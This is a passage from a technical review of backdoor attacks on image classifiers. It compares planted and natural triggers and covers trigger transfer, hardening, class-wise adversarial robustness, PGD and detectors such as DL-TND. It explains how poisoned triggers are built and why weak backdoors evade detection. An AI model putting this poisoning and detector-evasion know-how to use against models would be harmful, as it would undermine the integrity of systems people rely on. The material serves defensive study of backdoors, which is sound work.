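Some of the 315 are also less alarming than others. One kind of trigger replaces half the image with half of another picture, such as an aeroplane. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Tao's group call this unsurprising, and a person might also hesitate over how to label such an image. Triggers that slightly warp an image succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average, so this planted attack has no real natural counterpart. The researchers also tried a kind of trigger that wasn't on their list of planted attacks. It changes an image's spatial frequencies (roughly, how much fine and coarse detail it contains), and it succeeded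 89% of the time on average across 20 models.

### Are natural triggers as strong as planted ones?

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones. Evidence from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, suggests otherwise for at least one task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for effective patches on clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. The patches came in three sizes and were placed either on the sign or in the background. The patched images were processed in nearly the same way as the training images.

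The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as did the triggers that the programme had planted. On poisoned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Once the researchers excluded those cases, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to attack, and no small patch on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the planted triggers.

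Larger patches were much more effective. A 48-by-48-pixel square in the corner of a 256-by-256 image had consistently high success rates, probably because the model treated it as the main sign. The pattern on the patch also mattered. Black squares and random noise in the background didn't cause the error at any size, so a foreign object in the image isn't enough.

Two differences between the studies could explain the gap. Many of the traffic-sign models had undergone adversarial training, which uses perturbed images with their correct labels. Tao's group mostly studied ordinary models and, for each one, reported results for the most successful of several target classes. Both studies found patterns that work on clean models, but the traffic-sign results show that such patterns can be considerably less reliable than planted triggers of the same form.

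### Where natural triggers come from

The simplest explanation is that the training data contain a shortcut. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so the classifier learns to associate pitches with schools. It may then label a base with a pitch as a school. An adversary could build a pitch on a base, and it would work like a backdoor trigger even though every training label was correct.

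The same report proposes a way to measure such shortcuts without searching for a pattern. For a true class y and an attribute that can take the values z and z′, such as two kinds of lighting, it compares

effect = P(error | attribute = z, class = y) − P(error | attribute = z′, class = y)

Holding the true class fixed keeps real differences between the classes out of the comparison. The method assumes that the attributes are independent of one another and of the class, which is often untrue in real photographs. It also counts every error, whichever wrong class the model predicts, so it measures how easily the model misclassifies images of a class but doesn't identify which class they are mistaken for.

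Tao's group tested the data explanation by checking whether triggers carry over between models trained on CIFAR-10. They built each trigger to work on three networks of different designs at once, then tried it on five others. Most triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time on the new networks. One trigger that changed the whole image succeeded only about half the time on three of them, still far above the 10% expected from random guessing. Triggers built on two networks from the same design family generally worked better within that family than outside it.

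The researchers also retrained one network while changing a single training setting at a time. A smaller batch (fewer images per training step) lowered the existing triggers' success rate by about 20 percentage points. The triggers still worked around half the time or more, and most other settings had less effect.

These results suggest that the dataset matters more than the architecture. But the transfer test changed the network and kept the data the same, so the shared weakness could also come from something else the networks have in common, such as their convolutional layers. A direct test would remove a suspected shortcut from the data and retrain. The transfer test also used only one target class, "cat", and one pair, dog to cat. Dogs and cats look alike, so triggers for that pair may transfer unusually well.

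The appearance of some triggers supports the data explanation. In *DECK*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a change of colour tone that made a clean ImageNet model classify 96% of fish images as "bird". The new tones resembled those of real bird photographs, which suggests that the model had relied too much on colour. Natural triggers may also be hard to filter out once a model is in use, because they exploit features that the model needs to classify clean images.

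TrojAI provides weaker evidence. In one round, half of the clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged as poisoned had been trained on the same one of the eleven datasets. That dataset may produce natural triggers, or the detectors may work poorly on models trained on it. Reese and colleagues did not establish which.

Wang, Zhai and colleagues offer a competing explanation by extending their theory about nearly linear units in the network to natural backdoors. Their defence, which resets those units during training, cut the average success rate of planted triggers by a factor of about 55, but that of natural triggers by a factor of only 1.75. Nearly linear units may contribute to natural triggers, but this result gives little reason to think they are the main cause.

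### The distance between two classes

Tao, Liu and colleagues, in *Model Orthogonalization*, measure the weakness between two classes by the size of the trigger that an attacker needs:

distance(a → b) = size of the smallest trigger that sends most images of class a to class b

This distance differs from the distance between one image and a boundary. An image near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it, but a shared trigger has to move most of the class across, including images far from the boundary. The distance also depends on which class is the source and which is the target, so it fills one cell of the grid of source and target classes.

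In a clean ImageNet model, the smallest trigger that made the model classify dogs as cats had a size of 1,058, measured as the sum of the changes in the red, green and blue values. The smallest trigger from turtle to bird had a size of 615, equivalent to a square of about 14 by 14 pixels. The model therefore separated turtles from birds less securely than dogs from cats, although people would expect the opposite. Triggers recovered from three poisoned models had sizes between these two values, so size alone could not distinguish planted triggers from natural ones.

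Short distances between classes may have two causes. Dogs and cats share many visible features, so a small change can make the model mistake one for the other. Turtles and birds share few, so a small trigger between them probably exploits a low-level pattern that the model relies on too heavily. A repair should help more with the second cause, because a model can stop relying on an accidental pattern, but dogs and cats will still share many features.

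*Model Orthogonalization* tests this with a training method called hardening. For a pair of classes, the method finds the smallest triggers in both directions, stamps them on images from the corresponding source classes, and trains the network to keep the original labels. It then searches again, since the network may now be vulnerable to a different pattern. Training both directions together keeps one repair from moving the boundary back and undoing the other. The method also spends more time on pairs whose distance is still growing. The distance soon stops growing for pairs such as cat and dog, but can increase further for turtle and bird.

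Hardening more than doubled the average distance in normally trained models and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. In the ImageNet example, the order of the distances matched human intuition after hardening, and the triggers began to look like parts of the target class, such as a bird's body for "bird". This is good evidence that at least some of the original short distances came from avoidable shortcuts.

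In their study of downloaded models, Tao, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of training to test how far its protection extends. Hardening a CIFAR-10 classifier against patches lowered their success rate from 95.0% to 26.9% and the classifier's accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. The 26.9% rate is for patches found by a new search on the hardened model, so the protection was not limited to the patches used in training.

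The protection was mostly limited to triggers of a similar kind:

| | Before hardening | After hardening with patches | After hardening with feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Success of patches | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
| Success of colour filters | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Success of style changes | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |
| Success of triggers that replace half the image | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

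Different kinds of trigger can therefore each force the same class in one model, and a long distance for one kind doesn't imply a long distance for another. *DECK* measures changes to the whole image separately, by how far they move the image's features in another network. Among versions of one CIFAR-10 model, those with longer distances by this measure were harder to attack.

Ordinary adversarial training gave less protection for the accuracy it sacrificed. Tao's group tested five ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained to resist single-input attacks. Against the weaker versions of this training, patches within the size limit still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Only the strongest version raised the patch size needed for an attack above the limit, and that network's accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normally trained one.

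### How much do classes differ?

Tao's group tried five or six randomly chosen target classes for each model. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, almost all of the patch triggers they found had success rates above 80%. An attacker can therefore force most classes in these models with a small patch, so finding a natural trigger for one class is little evidence that the class is unusual. The classes differ only in degree, and the paper's main table can't be used to rank them because it gives only the best result for each model.

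The turtle and dog examples show that the size of the necessary trigger is more informative. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, some classes are naturally easier for a model to distinguish, which can make them look suspicious to a detector even without an attack.

The most detailed comparison covers how easily images leave each class. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed one perturbation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes without using any images. They replaced the network with a linear approximation by removing its activation functions (such as the ReLU) and changing how it pools neighbouring values. In this approximation, each class i has a single vector u_i that shows how strongly each pixel raises its logit. The perturbation for class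 j is

v_j = ε · sign(average of u_i over the other classes − u_j)

It raises or lowers each pixel by ε to reduce the logit of class j relative to the average logit of the other classes.

On VGG-16, these perturbations changed the labels of 46% of images on average. The rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. The differences between classes were largely similar on ResNet-18, where the rate for the same class differed by only 11 percentage points on average. These differences therefore appear to come partly from the classes or their training images, unlike the one-pixel exceptions described earlier, which varied from network to network.

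Gupta and colleagues conclude that some classes are inherently harder to misclassify with universal perturbations, but their linear approximation of the network may explain part of the difference between classes. When they computed a separate approximation around each image, still pushing towards the average of the other classes, the attack succeeded 96% of the time. Using one approximation for the whole network lowered this to 46%. The approximation may therefore be poor for classes with success rates below 20%, and a better attack might still push their images out. The experiment also measured how easily images leave a class, whereas Tao's group measured how easily images enter one, so neither result can substitute for the other.

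### Planted triggers that also work on clean models

Some published attacks first optimise a trigger on a clean model and then train another model to respond to it. The finished model may respond strongly even if the training added almost nothing. A simple check is to apply the same trigger to a clean model:

planted effect = success rate on the poisoned model − success rate on a clean model

Wang and Zhao (2025) ran this check in *BackWeak* on attacks against knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The attacker poisons the teacher, hoping that the student will inherit the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the trigger from an earlier attack, ADBA, succeeded 94.4% of the time on a clean teacher and 97.6% on a poisoned one. Poisoning therefore added only about 3 percentage points to the trigger's success rate, while lowering the teacher's accuracy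 from 90.6% to 73.8%. With standard distillation, the trigger worked slightly less often on three students of the poisoned teacher than on their clean counterparts.

On a set of 50 ImageNet classes, by contrast, almost all of the same attack's effect came from poisoning. Its trigger succeeded only 1.2% of the time on a clean teacher and 90.1% on a poisoned one. Poisoning also reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 27.3%. The original ADBA code was not public, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version and chose the limit on the trigger's strength. The exact figures may therefore not apply to the original.

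Wang and Zhao also examined SCAR, an attack meant to stay inactive in the teacher and take effect only in the student. They tested a simplified version with triggers of increasing strength. The weakest, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, raised the target class's average probability on a clean teacher by 14 percentage points, and fewer than 5% of attacks on the students succeeded. At 32/255, the rise on the clean teacher was 90 points, and 84% to 88% of attacks on the students succeeded. Attacks on the students thus succeeded more often when the trigger had a larger effect on a clean model, which supports Wang and Zhao's view that the trigger was responsible for most of the attack's success. However, their simplified version left out part of the original training procedure, so the test doesn't measure how much that part would have added.

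Wang and Zhao call a trigger weak if it raises the share of images that a clean model assigns to the target by no more than a small margin, typically 10 percentage points. They designed one that succeeded 4.9% of the time on a clean CIFAR-10 teacher and 99.97% after poisoned training, so the poisoning added about 95 points. A plain white square of 5 by 5 pixels raised the target's average probability on a clean teacher by only 0.6 points, but it succeeded 98.5% of the time after the same training. Nobody searched for the model's weaknesses to design the white square or the black and noisy patches in the traffic-sign tests. A high success rate is therefore much stronger evidence of poisoning when the trigger is an arbitrary pattern than when someone optimised it on a clean model.

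## Which classes do single-input attacks hit, and does poisoning change that?

An attacker who computes a new change for every image doesn't need a planted or natural trigger. In clean models, such attacks succeed far more often on some classes than on others. Poisoning can make the attacked images more likely to be classified as the target class, but an auditor can't recognise that effect without knowing how uneven the results were before the poisoning.

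### Projected gradient descent

Most experiments on this question use projected gradient descent, or PGD. It searches for the change r that raises the classifier's loss on the correct label y as far as possible:

maximise −log p_y(x + r) subject to |r_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The attack works in small steps:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
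3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, typically for 5 to 20 rounds in all.

How far an attack can move an input depends on the number and size of its steps as well as ε. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) trained income classifiers against attacks that took ten steps of 0.01, with a nominal limit of 0.3. Each of these attacks started from the clean input, so no coordinate could move more than 0.1. The test attacks used a random start and larger steps, which can reach the full limit.

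This version of PGD is untargeted, meaning that the attacker doesn't choose the wrong class. For a linear classifier, the gradient in step 2 is

Σ_k p_k (w_k − w_y)

In a linear classifier, a gradient attack moves the image along the weight vector of each wrong class k in proportion to that class's current probability p_k. A deep network behaves similarly, with the gradient of each logit in place of the weight vector. An untargeted attack therefore tends to end in the class that was already second most likely, unless another class has an unusually large gradient. Resemblance between classes affects p_k, and a backdoor can affect the size and direction of the gradient.

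### The weakest classes on CIFAR-10

PGD with the usual limit of 8/255 defeats an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image, whatever its class. Researchers therefore compare classes on networks that have had adversarial training, which runs the attack inside the training loop:

minimise over the weights: average of max_r [ −log p_y(x + r) ]

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) compared four versions of adversarial training. The table shows the share of test images that two of the resulting networks still labelled correctly under a PGD attack.

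| Class | Standard adversarial training | Most robust of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| Car | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 41.0% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 34.5% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 47.9% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 51.5% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 67.6% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 70.5% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 76.9% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 73.2% |
| All classes | 52.1% | 60.7% |

With standard adversarial training, the attack succeeded on about 65% of birds, cats, deer and dogs, but on 33% of cars, ships and trucks. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of training examples can't explain the difference. Cat was the weakest class and car the strongest in all 20 combinations of the four training methods and five attacks.

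Other datasets also have gaps between classes. The largest was 6 percentage points on handwritten digits, 40 to 50 points on several sets of small colour photographs, and up to 80 points among twelve randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

How robust a class appears also depends on the attack. Tian and colleagues built a stronger version of PGD that rescales the network's confidence before computing the gradient. Compared with standard PGD, it lowered the most robust network's accuracy from 34.5% to 17.6% on cats and from 47.9% to 23.0% on deer, but only from 70.5% to 66.9% on horses. Standard PGD had therefore overstated the robustness of the weakest classes and understated the gap between classes.

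*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) found the same weak classes without running any attack. It tested 17 CIFAR-10 networks from a public ranking of robust models, scoring each image by how far the probability of its correct class exceeded that of the next most likely class. The scores were scaled to give a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the predicted label. Cat had the lowest average score in 13 of the networks and dog in the other four. Car had the highest in ten, horse in five and truck in two.

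Shah and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the data, not the training method. The networks were trained in very different ways, which supports this conclusion. But they were all trained on CIFAR-10, so the audit can't show whether the difficulty with cats is general or specific to that dataset.

They also report that more robust networks have larger gaps between classes. This is true of the difference between the highest and lowest score, but a network with low scores everywhere has little room for a large difference. Their relative measure, a Gini coefficient that runs from 0 for perfect equality towards 1, gives nearly the opposite result. In proportion to overall robustness, the gaps were smaller in the most robust networks, with coefficients between 0.11 and 0.14 for the five networks with the highest average scores and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the five with the lowest.

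### Similar neighbours

Single-input attacks can easily make a classifier confuse classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs. Tian and colleagues counted which wrong class each attacked image was given. On CIFAR-10, most errors confused one animal with another or one vehicle with another. On a similar dataset, STL-10, the attack almost never made the classifier label a dog as a truck. Among house-number digits, it often made the classifier confuse 6 and 8.

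In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion. They found differences between classes across many datasets, network designs and training schedules, and attribute them at least partly to features that some classes share. Adversarial training seemed to increase the differences.

Resemblance between classes may not fully explain why some are more brittle. Frogs and horses are animals too, yet networks were nearly as robust on them as on aeroplanes. Variety within a class may also matter. Cats appear in many poses and against many backgrounds, and a class with widely scattered images may be harder to enclose in one decision region.

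### Two classes with different spreads

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) isolates the effect of spread with a model of two equally frequent classes. Each class is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points, one centred at −θ and the other at θ, and one cloud is K times as wide as the other. The paper proves that the best linear classifier makes more errors on the wide class, and that the best classifier under attack favours the tight class even more.

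A version with one coordinate shows why. Suppose the centres are 6 apart, the tight class has a standard deviation of 1, and the wide class has a standard deviation of 2. The classifier is a single boundary at distance b from the tight class's centre. If Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v, the two error rates are

tight class: Φ(−b)

wide class: Φ(−(6 − b) / 2)

The average error is smallest where the two curves have equal height, at b = 2.22. If an attacker moves every point by 1 towards the boundary, the distances b and 6 − b each shrink by 1, and the best boundary moves to b = 2.66.

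| Choice of boundary | b | Clean error, tight class | Clean error, wide class | Error under attack, tight class | Error under attack, wide class | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal clean errors | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Standard training | 2.22 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Adversarial training | 2.66 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |

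With the standard boundary, the attack does more harm to the tight class, because a step of 1 is a full standard deviation for that class but only half of one for the wide class. Adversarial training reverses this by moving the boundary towards the wide class. The move removes more errors among the tightly packed points than it adds among the scattered ones, so the average error falls while the wide class's error rises.

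Classes with equal clean errors can have very different errors under attack. In the table's row with equal clean errors, both classes are wrong 2.3% of the time on clean data, but the attack raises one class's error to 15.9% and the other's to only 6.7%. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives a similar example in which a classifier labels three classes about equally well, although one lies much closer to a boundary than the others. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) also studies two Gaussians and finds that requiring equal errors and requiring robustness move the boundary in opposite directions. In the table, requiring equal errors moves it from 2.22 to 2.00, and requiring robustness moves it from 2.22 to 2.66.

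The distance between the classes also matters, not only their spread. *DAFA* (2024) proves, for a related pair of Gaussians, that moving the centres apart reduces both the wide class's error and the gap between the two classes' errors. In the example above, moving the centres from 6 apart to 8 apart would lower the error under attack from 4.8% to 1.3% for one class and from 12.1% to 3.0% for the other. Spread therefore raises a class's error most when another class is close, which may be why it's hard to separate the two explanations in real data.

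Unequal numbers of training examples can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) gives the two Gaussian classes the same spread but different frequencies. Robust training lowers accuracy on both classes, and the imbalance widens the accuracy gap between them. Imbalance can't be the cause on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size, but it may be in medical or traffic data, where some classes are rare.

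### Can training protect the weak classes?

If adversarial training favours some classes over others, a different training rule might help the weak ones. Several methods give these classes more weight in the loss or train them against perturbations of a different size. Benz and colleagues found that changing the weights reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, used training labels that give the correct class a probability of 1 − γ and divide γ among the others. With γ = 0.2 for every class, a ResNet-18 correctly labelled 24.2% and 30.9% of attacked images from its two weakest CIFAR-10 classes. With γ = 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones, those rates rose to 30.2% and 39.1%.

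The average over all ten classes hardly changed, going from 52.12% to 52.36%, so the other eight classes must have lost about 12 percentage points between them, or an average of 1.5 points each. Robustness did shift from strong classes to weak ones, but each strong class lost little. The trade-off that Benz and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable, although even the improved network mislabelled about 70% of attacked images in its worst class.

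### Are classes that are easy to leave also easy to enter?

Which classes are easy to attack depends on whether the cause is shared features or a difference in spread. If cats and dogs share features, a small change can make the classifier mistake a cat for a dog as easily as a dog for a cat, so it is easy to push inputs out of either class and into the other. If one class is more spread out, adversarial training moves the boundary towards it, which makes it easy to push inputs out of that class but hard to push them in. In the Gaussian example, 12.1% of the wide class's points cross the boundary under attack, compared with 4.8% of the tight class's points.

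Tian and colleagues found that confusions between classes were roughly symmetric on all six of their datasets. If the symmetry were exact for every pair, with as many cats becoming dogs as dogs becoming cats, each class would receive as many images as it lost. This rough symmetry suggests that shared features matter more than spread on these datasets, and that the classes an untargeted attack can easily empty are mostly also the ones it fills. However, a targeted attack could also push images into classes that an untargeted one seldom reaches.

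Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, treat how easily images leave a class and how easily they enter one as separate problems. Their method varies the strength of the attack by source class, so that images from every class end up near a boundary during training. An added loss term pushes the network to spread the attacked images evenly over the wrong classes. This term would probably be unnecessary if making every class equally hard to leave also made every class equally hard to enter.

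### The pull of a planted backdoor

In the poisoned three-class network, a typical clean image of class 1 is closer to the target, class 3, than to class 2. The shortest step into class 3 points along w₃ − w₁ = (−1.5, −0.87, 2). The trigger changes only the third coordinate, so the cosine between the two directions is 0.76. An attacker who wants any error and doesn't know about the backdoor would therefore move the image into the target class with a perturbation that partly resembles the trigger.

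*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) found this effect in real networks, using untargeted adversarial examples made from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Clean networks spread the altered images almost evenly over the ten classes. Networks with a WaNet backdoor, whose trigger slightly warps the whole image, assigned more than 40% of them to the backdoor's target class, whichever of the ten classes that was. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to other triggers and to ImageNet. It also found the effect with all-to-all backdoors, where networks tended to assign altered images from each source class to that class's target.

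Niu's group counted only the final labels, so their even spread can hide strongly uneven confusions between particular classes, like those that Tian and colleagues found. Suppose that an attack makes the classifier label every cat as a dog, every dog as a cat, and so on in pairs. Each class then receives a tenth of all the images, although all the images from any one class get the same wrong label.

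Even a clean network may assign mislabelled images unevenly across classes. In Tian's network with standard adversarial training, cats made up 16% of the successfully attacked images and cars 6%. If the confusions were symmetric, "cat" would also receive 16% of the mislabelled images and "car" 6%, without any poisoning. A share of 40% is still well above this, but a share of 15% on CIFAR-10 would be little evidence of poisoning.

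Mu and colleagues also compared the features of attacked and triggered images. For WaNet, the average distance between them was 48 when the attacked image came from a clean model and 16 when it came from the poisoned one. For a backdoor that blends in a second picture, the distances were 124 and 75. The smaller distances fit the idea that the adversarial attack activates the backdoor, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. Images in the same class tend to have similar features, and the poisoned model assigns most triggered images and many attacked ones to the target class.

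Niu and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a linear classifier whose training images lie in a limited subspace. The trigger adds a fixed pattern P to an image. If the classifier separates the clean images by a sufficient margin τ, and the attack is small enough, the cosine between the adversarial perturbation and P is at least

(√2 − 1) a / √( (√2 − 1)² a² + (a + c)² )

where a is the number of poisoned images times |P|², and c = √2 K / (exp(τ) + K) for K classes. They conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger. The formula promises less than that, since it can't exceed 0.38 however many images the attacker poisons, which allows an angle of more than 67 degrees. That is still far from chance, because two random directions among the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

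### Where the pull is weak

Karayalçin and colleagues tested the same idea on the poisoned vision transformers whose backdoor directions they had measured. They ran five steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255 on 3,200 clean images per model. In the CIFAR-100 models poisoned with WaNet, only 1.9% to 4.1% of the attacked images reached the target class. That is more than the 1% an even spread would have given, but other classes drew similar numbers, so nobody could have identified the target from the totals.

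Their counts for models with 10% poisoned data show how much the pull varies:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small patch | 19.6% | 7.6% | No result |
| TrojanNN: optimised patch | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended: second picture over the whole image | 19.5% | 0.2% | No result |
| WaNet: slight warping | 37.6% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
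| SSBA: faint pattern that varies by image | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| BPP: fewer colour levels | 20.5% | 41.5% | No result |
| Even spread over all classes | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's target class received more than an even share (10%) of single-input attacks in all 18 models, some of which were poisoned at lower rates. But its share passed 40% in only one model. In most of the others it was between 11% and 21%, which is too close to the uneven shares seen in clean models to identify a poisoned class.

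Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on having few classes. This makes sense geometrically, because an attacked image lands in the target class only if that class is closer than all the others, and with 100 classes, an image is more likely to have another class nearby. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, 69.5% of the attacked images landed in the target class with one faint trigger.

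The visibility of the trigger also matters. PGD is allowed to change each pixel only slightly, so it can imitate a slight change to the colours but not a bright patch. The models' activations are consistent with this. For WaNet on CIFAR-100, the attacked images that reached the target had moved in a direction with an average cosine of about 0.7 to the backdoor direction in the middle layers, while the other attacked images had a slightly negative cosine. For the BadNets patch, both groups had a cosine of about 0.1 in those layers and separated clearly only near the output, so the images that reached the target had apparently done so without using the backdoor.

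Two differences could explain why Niu's group found a much stronger pull. Niu's group used convolutional networks, while Karayalçin's group used transformers, which may store the same trigger differently. In the 2022 experiments, Niu's group also tuned the perturbation strength for each backdoor, whereas Karayalçin's group used the same setting throughout. The fixed setting is closer to a real inspection, because an auditor who doesn't know the backdoor can't tune the attack to it. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

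### Comparing two perturbations for each class

A detector can look for the backdoor's shortcut without relying on where untargeted attacks end. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, propose one that needs the model's weights and a few clean images of each class. They call it the data-limited TrojanNet detector, or DL-TND. (The same paper describes another detector that needs no data.) For each class k, DL-TND works as follows:

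1. Find one universal pattern, with a mask, that changes the labels of images from the other classes but leaves images of class k in class k. The search penalises large masks, and it doesn't specify which labels the changed images should receive.
2. For each image from another class, find a separate pattern and mask that push that image into class k.
3. Apply both patterns to the image, one at a time, and record the feature vector just before the final part of the network in each case.
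4. Compute the cosine between the two feature vectors. It is close to 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they have little in common.
5. Take the median cosine over the images, or another quantile, and flag class k if it exceeds a threshold.

The idea is that a backdoor gives both searches the same easy solution. If k is the target class, a pattern like the trigger moves every other image into k and keeps k's own images there, as step 1 requires. The quickest way to push a single image into k should use the same shortcut. A clean network has no such shared shortcut. In one poisoned network that Wang and colleagues examined, the cosines for the target class were close to 1. Those for the other classes, and for every class of a clean network, scattered around 0.

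The test covered 85 poisoned and 85 clean networks of three designs, trained on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and nine ImageNet classes. With a threshold of 0.7, DL-TND flagged 82 of the poisoned networks and one clean one, for a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 1%. Neural Cleanse, which compares the sizes of reconstructed triggers, flagged 48 poisoned networks and 31 clean ones. DL-TND's rates depend on the threshold, and for values between 0.54 and 0.896, Wang and colleagues claim only that it catches more than 76.5% of poisoned networks and clears more than 82% of clean ones.

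DL-TND has an advantage over tests based on trigger size, because some clean models have natural triggers as small as planted ones. It also avoids the weakness of the PGD experiments on patches. Its masks limit how many pixels may change but not by how much, so its search can rebuild a bright patch.

The cosine may partly measure whether the two patterns lead to the same class, not just whether they share a shortcut. Step 2 always sends an image to class k, but step 1 may send it anywhere. If the universal pattern sends most images to k, the two feature vectors will look alike even without a shared shortcut. This could also happen in a clean network where k is a dominant label. A fairer comparison would require both patterns to lead to k, or include clean networks with a strong dominant label. The single false alarm suggests the problem was rare among the 85 clean networks, which differed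 only in design, dataset and training settings.

Weak backdoors were harder to detect. Wang and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC fell from 0.99 when the trigger worked 99% of the time to 0.91 when it worked 65% of the time and 0.82 when it worked 30% of the time. An all-to-all backdoor would probably be harder to detect too, since its trigger doesn't send all the other classes to a single class k.

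### Does adversarial training help against backdoors?

If adversarial examples resemble triggered images, training on them with their correct labels should weaken a backdoor. Mu and colleagues used this to repair a poisoned network. They perturbed images with a PGD-style attack on the network, trained it briefly on those images with the correct labels, and then trained it on clean images to restore its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a patch trigger fell from 100% to 1.1% and WaNet's fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, while accuracy stayed above 94%. These rates are for the planted triggers only, so alternative triggers may still work.

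Adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data has had mixed results. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises several experiments in which models that were more resistant to some adversarial attacks became more vulnerable to backdoors. One plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore any feature that a small perturbation can erase. A solid trigger patch survives such perturbations, so it becomes one of the most reliable features left.

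*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports the opposite result on handwritten digits. The attacker drew an "X" on some training images and labelled them 0. With ordinary training, the trigger worked every time, even when only 5% of the data was poisoned, but with adversarial training it never worked more than 5% of the time. The adversarially trained network's error on its training data rose from 2% to 33% as the attacker poisoned more of it, which suggests that the network was failing to fit the false labels rather than learning the trigger as a shortcut. A defender could treat such a rise as a sign of poisoning.

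These results conflict less if the outcome depends on whether the training perturbations can imitate or remove the trigger. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) supports this view. It compares training with several kinds of perturbation, including limited pixel changes and small spatial distortions, and finds that the kind used strongly affects how well the network resists a given trigger. All of them defeated WaNet easily. WaNet's trigger is a warping slight enough to be hard for a person to notice, which also makes it easier for small perturbations to imitate or remove.

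Stronger adversarial training isn't always better against natural triggers. Tao and colleagues also searched for triggers that alter the features of the whole image, using the same five adversarially trained ImageNet networks they had tested with patches. The best such trigger succeeded 20% of the time in a network trained against perturbations of size 1, but a trigger within the size limit succeeded 60% of the time in another network trained against perturbations three times as large.

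## What do random and unfamiliar inputs reveal about a class?

A tester can give a network inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as random noise, and record the labels it assigns. If nearly all the noise is assigned to one class, that class may be the target of a backdoor. But unpoisoned networks often favour one class too, and some do so before any training.

### A favoured class before training

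Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) found in *Initial Guessing Bias* that many network designs favour some classes before training, when their weights are still random numbers. They passed CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs through untrained networks with two convolutional layers. One version used average pooling and the tanh activation function, whose outputs are centred on zero, and it usually labelled about half the images "dog". Another used ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, and it usually gave nearly all the images the same label.

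This happens because ReLU outputs are never negative, so each hidden unit has a positive average over the images. The logit of a class adds up these outputs with random weights. Its own average over the images, μ_c, therefore comes out higher for some classes than for others, and this head start is the same for every image. Whether it decides the label depends on how much the logits vary from image to image:

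γ = (variance of μ_c over random weights) / (variance of z_c over images)

For two classes and very wide layers, the theory implies that one class receives a share Φ(√γ · Z) of the inputs, where Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve and Φ(v) is the share of that curve below v. With a single hidden ReLU layer and random inputs, γ is 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47, and the favoured class typically gets 68% of the inputs. At γ = 4, it typically gets 91%.

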